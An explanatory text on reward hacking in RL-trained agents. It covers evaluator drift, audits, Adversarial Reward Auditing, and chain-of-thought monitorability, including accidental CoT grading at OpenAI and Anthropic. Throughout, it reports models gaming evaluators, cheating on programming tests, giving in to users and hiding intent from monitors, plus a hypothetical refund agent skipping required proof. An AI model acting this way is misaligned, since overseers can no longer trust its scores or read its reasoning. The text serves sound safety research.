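An evaluator can also change without training if it remembers its past judgements. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews evaluators that gather evidence and run checks before judging. Some store past failures or templates for criticism and consult them in later cases. This may make their judgements more consistent, but it can also carry a mistake forward or keep an outdated judgement in use. For example, a refund evaluator that once accepted a customer's word as proof might treat that case as a precedent. Inflated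 grades in an agent's own memory similarly encourage it to repeat mistakes.

You et al. also warn that training with verdicts as rewards can reinforce an evaluator's systematic errors. They describe these risks but do not measure them. They found few evaluators that keep useful experience across cases, so there is little evidence yet on how serious the problem is.

For the refund agent, a sensible compromise is to freeze the evaluator during each round and retrain it between rounds on newly labelled runs. The shop should then score the same runs with both the old and new evaluators, so that it doesn't mistake a more lenient evaluator for a better agent.

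### Measuring drift over four rounds

Suppose the shop trains its refund agent for four rounds against a frozen evaluator. In each round, people check 200 randomly chosen runs without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The shop also has an anchor set, a fixed collection of trajectories with trusted labels that nobody uses for tuning. All the figures are invented:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
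|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training evaluator approves | 70% | 78% | 86% | 93% |
| Separate evaluator approves | 69% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| People judge sound | 66% | 73% | 74% | 67% |
| Gap between training evaluator and people | 4 points | 5 points | 12 points | 26 points |
| Training evaluator's agreement with the anchor labels | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The agent improved in round 2, barely changed in round 3 and probably got worse in round 4. A team that looked only at the first row would deploy the round 4 agent.

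The anchor set couldn't reveal the drift, because neither the evaluator nor the anchor trajectories changed and so the result stayed the same. But in round 4, people rejected 33% of the agent's runs while the evaluator approved 93% of all runs. The evaluator must therefore have approved at least 26 of every 33 unsound runs, so its leniency towards this agent's mistakes was at least 79%. The same calculation for round 1 gives a minimum of only 12%.

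Audits are noisy as well. With 200 runs, each audit figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the fall from 74% to 67% could be chance. The growth of the gap from 5 to 26 points is much too large to be chance. The warning in round 3, when the gap grew from 5 to 12 points, is harder to judge, because the shop would have to audit about 320 runs per round for a change of that size to reach two standard errors.

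### Anchor sets, blind audits and separate evaluators

Developers can retest an evaluator on an anchor set to see whether it has changed after retraining, a new prompt or an update to the software that runs the model. Like any test of an evaluator, the set needs sound runs as well as faulty ones. Developers should not choose evaluators by their anchor results. If they try 20 prompts and keep the one with the highest agreement, the anchor set has become tuning data, and they will need another set to find out how good the evaluator is.

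The set will gradually become less like the agent's current work. The shop can add a new batch of labelled runs each round, but should report results for the old and new batches separately. If the evaluator does well on the old batch and badly on the new one, the agent has probably either started taking steps that are unfamiliar to the evaluator or found a way to exploit it.

Audits of fresh runs directly measure the gap between scores and quality. The raters shouldn't know a run's score or which round it came from. Mixing in some runs from round 1 helps detect a change in the raters' standard. If they now reject many runs they used to accept, the shop should relabel the older sample before comparing rounds.

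An audit should include some of the highest-scoring runs, where exploits are likely to collect. Beigi and colleagues analyzed responses that scored above 0.85. In the setting that rewarded agreement with users, 32 were genuine and 74 were exploits. In the programming setting, only 2 were genuine and 303 were exploits. These models had trained under heavy pressure to raise their scores, so the proportions will usually be less extreme in other systems. A team that oversamples high scores must weight the results before estimating the quality of all its runs.

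A second evaluator that plays no part in training costs less than human reviewers and can score every run. In the invented table, its scores rose more slowly than the training evaluator's but did not show the fall in round 4, which could happen if the two evaluators shared some blind spots.

The judges that Wang and colleagues used to check their results show how much the choice of evaluator can matter. They trained one model with rewards from their new judge and another with rewards from a judge trained only on choosing the better response. Four other models then compared the two models' answers:

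| Model that compared the answers | New judge's model wins | Other model wins | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 17.3 points |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% | 5.5 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 5.6 points |

All four preferred the same model, which is good evidence of an improvement, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. An OpenAI model helped calculate the new judge's process rewards, so a preference it shares with GPT-5.1 might explain part of the lead under GPT-5.1, though not the even larger lead under Gemini.

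### Limiting how far the agent can move

The penalty for departing from a reference model, which usually accompanies GRPO, is also a common way to contain drift. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the agent's probabilities differ from those of the reference. If $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, training maximises

$$\text{score} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence}$$

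The penalty slows useful changes as well as exploits. In Beigi and colleagues' test with Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the model's rate of giving in to users who disagreed with it from 67.6% to 53.8%, but also lowered its helpfulness score from 79.2 to 70.1.

As with repeated filtering of runs, limiting how much the agent changes in each round doesn't limit the total change if every round starts from the latest agent. A bad habit that can at most double in a round could still spread from 1% of runs to 64% in six rounds. The limit gives people time to notice the habit, but this helps only if they audit every round and can return to an earlier version.

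### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi and colleagues propose looking for exploits before the main training starts. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, has two stages:

1. One model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a frozen evaluator. A small network, the Auditor, learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good responses, using the evaluator's internal numbers instead of its final score. The Hacker earns more when the Auditor takes its responses for genuine, so it keeps looking for exploits that are harder to detect.
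2. The researchers freeze the Auditor and train the model they actually want to use. A program reduces the reward for any response that the Auditor considers suspicious.

If $R$ is the evaluator's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severe the reduction is, the new reward is

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

A test compared 500 good responses with 500 exploits that had similarly high evaluator scores. The evaluator's average was 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits, while the Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a response that the Auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one it rates 0.21 keeps 4%.

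The table compares this method with several others on Llama 3.1 8B. Higher is better for helpfulness and problems solved, and lower is better for the other two columns.

| Training method | Gives in to users | Helpfulness | Cheats on programming tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Evaluator's score alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
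| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average score of several evaluators | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Evaluator retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the increase in agreement with users, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Retraining the evaluator on the Hacker's responses helped less, which suggests that the Auditor adds something beyond the examples. The programming result is less reassuring because the model still cheated almost five times as often as before training.

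The Auditor also does worse on exploits it wasn't trained on. In a separate experiment, ordinary training led to cheating on 61.3% of programming tasks. An Auditor trained on programming reduced this to 19.6%, but one trained only on agreement with users left it at 48.2%. Exploits can also spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only to cheat in programming gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2% before training. An audit of a refund agent should therefore include some tasks outside the area where someone first found an exploit.

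The method requires access to the evaluator's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. It also judges whole responses, so using it on single steps would require new training data and tests. Because the Auditor is frozen in the second stage, it could become less reliable as the agent changes, like any other frozen evaluator. Beigi and colleagues expect it to remain reliable because the Hacker's attacks on it were much stronger than an ordinary model's would be. Their results support this for the training runs they tried, but an agent trained for many more rounds may find exploits that the Hacker missed.

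A shop could use the first stage without building an Auditor. It could train a spare agent on simulated refunds solely to score high. People could then read the highest-scoring runs and add any exploits they find to the evaluator's training data, keeping separate examples for the anchor set.

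## Whether to train on scores of a model's private reasoning

An agent that has learned to exploit its evaluator may write about the exploit in its chain of thought. Developers who read that text can catch the problem even when the scores look good. If they also reward the agent for what it writes there, they may lose this warning.

### What to score and what to do with the score

An evaluator can score the work an agent presents, the actions it takes, or its private chain of thought. In the refund agent's third step, these might look like this:

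| What the evaluator scores | What the refund agent wrote or did |
|---|---|
| Presented work | A note in the customer's file: "Damage reported. Policy covers damage. Refund approved." |
| Action | Approved the claim with no photograph on file |
| Private chain of thought | "Asking for a photograph will slow this down. The customer sounds honest, so I'll skip it." |

Most of the mathematics evaluators scored solutions that models wrote for someone to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains why reasoning models are different. An older chatbot told to "think step by step" was still writing to the user and had to follow the usual rules for its answers. A reasoning model usually learns in training that nobody will penalise what it writes in its chain of thought.

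Reading an agent's private reasoning is also different from rewarding it. A monitor (a model or person that looks for signs of trouble) can read the reasoning in the table and stop the refund without changing the agent's weights. But if the monitor's verdict also lowers the agent's reward, training will change what the agent writes.

A developer can easily start rewarding an agent's reasoning by accident. If the developer discards runs that a monitor flags for worrying reasoning and fine-tunes the agent on the rest, the agent is being trained on the monitor's judgments, even though no reward formula includes them.

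### The case for rewarding it

Training on scores of an agent's private reasoning could teach it a sound method, which rewarding results alone may not do. The scores also cover mistakes that don't appear in the work the agent presents, such as rejecting a good plan for a bad reason.

Lightman and colleagues, who built PRM800K, also argued that rewarding steps has a safety benefit, because it directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. However, their models presented all of their written reasoning as the solution. The argument is weaker for private reasoning, which may be useful to developers mainly because it shows them reasoning that people would not endorse.

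### The case against

The argument against training on these scores is that private reasoning is informative because nobody grades it. On this view, a grader rewards how the reasoning looks, so grading can make it less informative.

There is good evidence that private reasoning is informative. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict aspects of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. In some, the researchers added a hint or otherwise changed the agent's situation, then tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and final answers alone.

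The absence of grading is only part of the explanation. OpenAI also notes that training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so the text contains work the model needs, which may be hard for a grader to remove. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that training on a grader's scores mostly affects text the model doesn't need to write. The refund agent's remark about saving time is an example. The agent could skip the photograph just as easily without the remark, but a monitor would lose the explanation.

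The claim that a grader rewards appearances is true of an ordinary evaluator, which sees only the text and may approve a phrase like "evidence reviewed" with nothing behind it. But a reward for reasoning doesn't have to depend on a grader's opinion. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information:

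$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output $Y$, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is what remains after reading the reasoning $C$. If the refund agent pays half the time and asks for a photograph half the time, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If its reasoning always lets a reader predict the choice with justified 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the reasoning is the same whichever choice the agent makes, the mutual information is zero.

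Bakker and Anwar report that this training made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose monitorability earlier training had deliberately reduced. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that hadn't been altered this way. This is a counterexample to the idea that rewarding reasoning always makes it less informative. But reasoning can predict an action without revealing the motive. For example, if an agent writes "I will pay now", the shop can predict the payment but can't tell why the agent skipped the check.

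Evidence indicates that training on ordinary graders' scores can make a model's reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that strong training pressure on the chain of thought could improve performance somewhat, but also led models to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

### When the rewards conflict

In other experiments, the chain of thought stayed readable under training pressure. In 2026, researchers proposed a way to predict, before training, whether the chain of thought will stay informative. A reward for reasoning acts on the text, while a reward for results acts on the computation that produces the answer. They predict that the chain of thought will become less informative when no honest description of that computation can also earn a high reward for reasoning.

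Here is how this might apply to the refund agent:

| Reward for results | Reward for private reasoning | Relation | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for fast refunds, with or without proof | Penalises plans to skip the proof | Conflict | Harder |
| Pays for fast refunds, with or without proof | Favours numbered paragraphs | Independent | Little change |
| Pays only for correct decisions based on proof | Favours careful use of evidence | Aligned | No harm, perhaps an improvement |

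In the first row, the agent earns the most by skipping the proof, but loses reward if it writes that plan down. In the second row, it can describe the same plan openly in numbered paragraphs. In the last row, reasoning that scores well also helps the agent reach the right decision, as supporters of rewarding reasoning hope.

The researchers tested these predictions on a task about backdoors in code and another about tracking coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on, because the models strongly tended to write down their work. This difficulty may be why some earlier experiments found no damage.

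A developer can use this framework to reject an obviously bad pair of rewards. It is less helpful when the reward for results has a loophole that nobody has noticed, which is also when the developer most needs a reliable monitor. For example, the shop might believe it is in the last row when a fault in its database check puts it in the first.

The framework also concerns reasoning that the model needs for its task. A model can leave out a passing remark about its goals and still describe all the work behind its answer, so a grader that penalises such remarks could remove useful evidence even when the rewards don't conflict.

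### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had been able to see several models' chains of thought during part of their training. It discovered this by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect such grading. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which reviewed them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to an OpenAI figure cited in the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

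OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence that the damage was probably small:

- Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, various amounts of training against the chain of thought failed to change certain properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

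Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The evidence makes a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely, but a small or specific loss could have gone undetected.

The review gives an example. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalises only those mentions. The share of all trajectories involved is

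$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints a figure ten times as large, which would match a rate of 1%.) Training could teach the model to stop mentioning these goals without otherwise changing its reasoning. The monitorability score would then stay the same. Comparing the graders' scores might not reveal the problem either. Redwood Research thinks that two graders with slightly different prompts could plausibly disagree 3% of the time even if neither saw the reasoning, which would hide a 1% effect from seeing it.

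Such a small share could still matter in a very large training run. The reviewer speculates that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, of which 1.5 in 100,000 would be 150 million. OpenAI keeps the amount of training secret for commercial reasons. Its staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their justification. OpenAI's separate experiments don't resolve this question, because a rare remark about goals may be easier to train away than a confident tone.

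The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying content. Even then, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs might develop the same problem.

Anthropic reported similar exposure in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to the same review. Redwood Research attributes this to a technical error that went unnoticed for a long time. A different error had already exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

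Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring, so protecting it was not a top priority. In the same post, written before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such training. Outsiders evidently find it hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether a grader had access to its reasoning.

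The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood suggests checking 100 random examples of the exact text that the graders receive. If 8% of the examples contain private reasoning, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

The chance would be 78% for OpenAI's 1.5% and at most 1% for Anthropic's smaller error. A better test for rare errors is to change the chain of thought in many trajectories, leave everything else the same, and see whether the scores change more than they do when the grader rescores unchanged trajectories.

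### Current policy

The leading companies have been moving towards a rule that lets monitors, but not graders, read a model's private reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which they described as potentially fragile. The paper's 41 authors include researchers from competing AI companies, but its recommendation is not binding.

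OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is to write safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls its guidelines initial and expects to change them.

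The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a guideline that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Other guidelines recommend live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and tamper-proof storage of agent transcripts. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't settle whether a developer may select fine-tuning examples based on the private reasoning in them.

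In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. This is a useful addition because a ban on grading prevents only one kind of damage, while an evaluation may detect a decline whatever caused it. (It could still miss rare remarks like those in Redwood's example.)

### Training on outputs alone

Private reasoning may become less informative even if graders never see it. Researchers have seen reinforcement learning on outputs change the chain of thought. Redwood Research suggests that a model may not distinguish sharply between its private reasoning and its output. For example, if graders reward careful, reassuring explanations to customers, the refund agent may start to write its private reasoning in the same style.

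Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood post, guesses that this sort of spillover has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidental grading did. Fine-tuning on text from earlier models can also make a new model's reasoning uninformative, since the model can copy reasoning that already had that flaw. Redwood Research therefore warns activists and AI companies against focusing too much on preventing direct training on the chain of thought.

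OpenAI's evidence has become less reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitorability did not materially decline over two frontier reinforcement learning runs and rose in their early stages. It cautioned that it had only two data points, and that limits on the length of reasoning or much larger training runs might still reduce monitorability.

Eleven months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect signs that a model may be hard to monitor. The first is how well the model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning. This ability improved with some architectural changes and when the underlying model was better at predicting text. The second is how well the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control.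 OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an early example. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes OpenAI's documentation for the model, which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once before writing each token, so it can do more work without writing it down. In one independent test, its odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limits how much of the change the architecture can explain, but it doesn't make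 Astra's reasoning easier to read.

All this makes it less likely that a ban on grading is a complete solution, but it isn't a good reason to start grading. Developers have less evidence to lose when a model's reasoning is already harder to read, but they also have little to gain from putting more pressure on it. They can instead teach sound methods by scoring the model's actions and the work it presents, though they should check whether this also changes the private reasoning.

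The refund agent's training evaluator could see the request, the tool calls, the tools' replies and the note in the customer's file. It can give step 3 a low score because the file contains no photograph, regardless of the agent's reasoning. A separate monitor can read the chain of thought and send worrying cases to a person. If that person finds that the agent skips photographs to save time, the shop can stop rewarding speed or require a photograph before the refund tool will pay. Either change addresses the behaviour without penalising the agent for writing down its reason.
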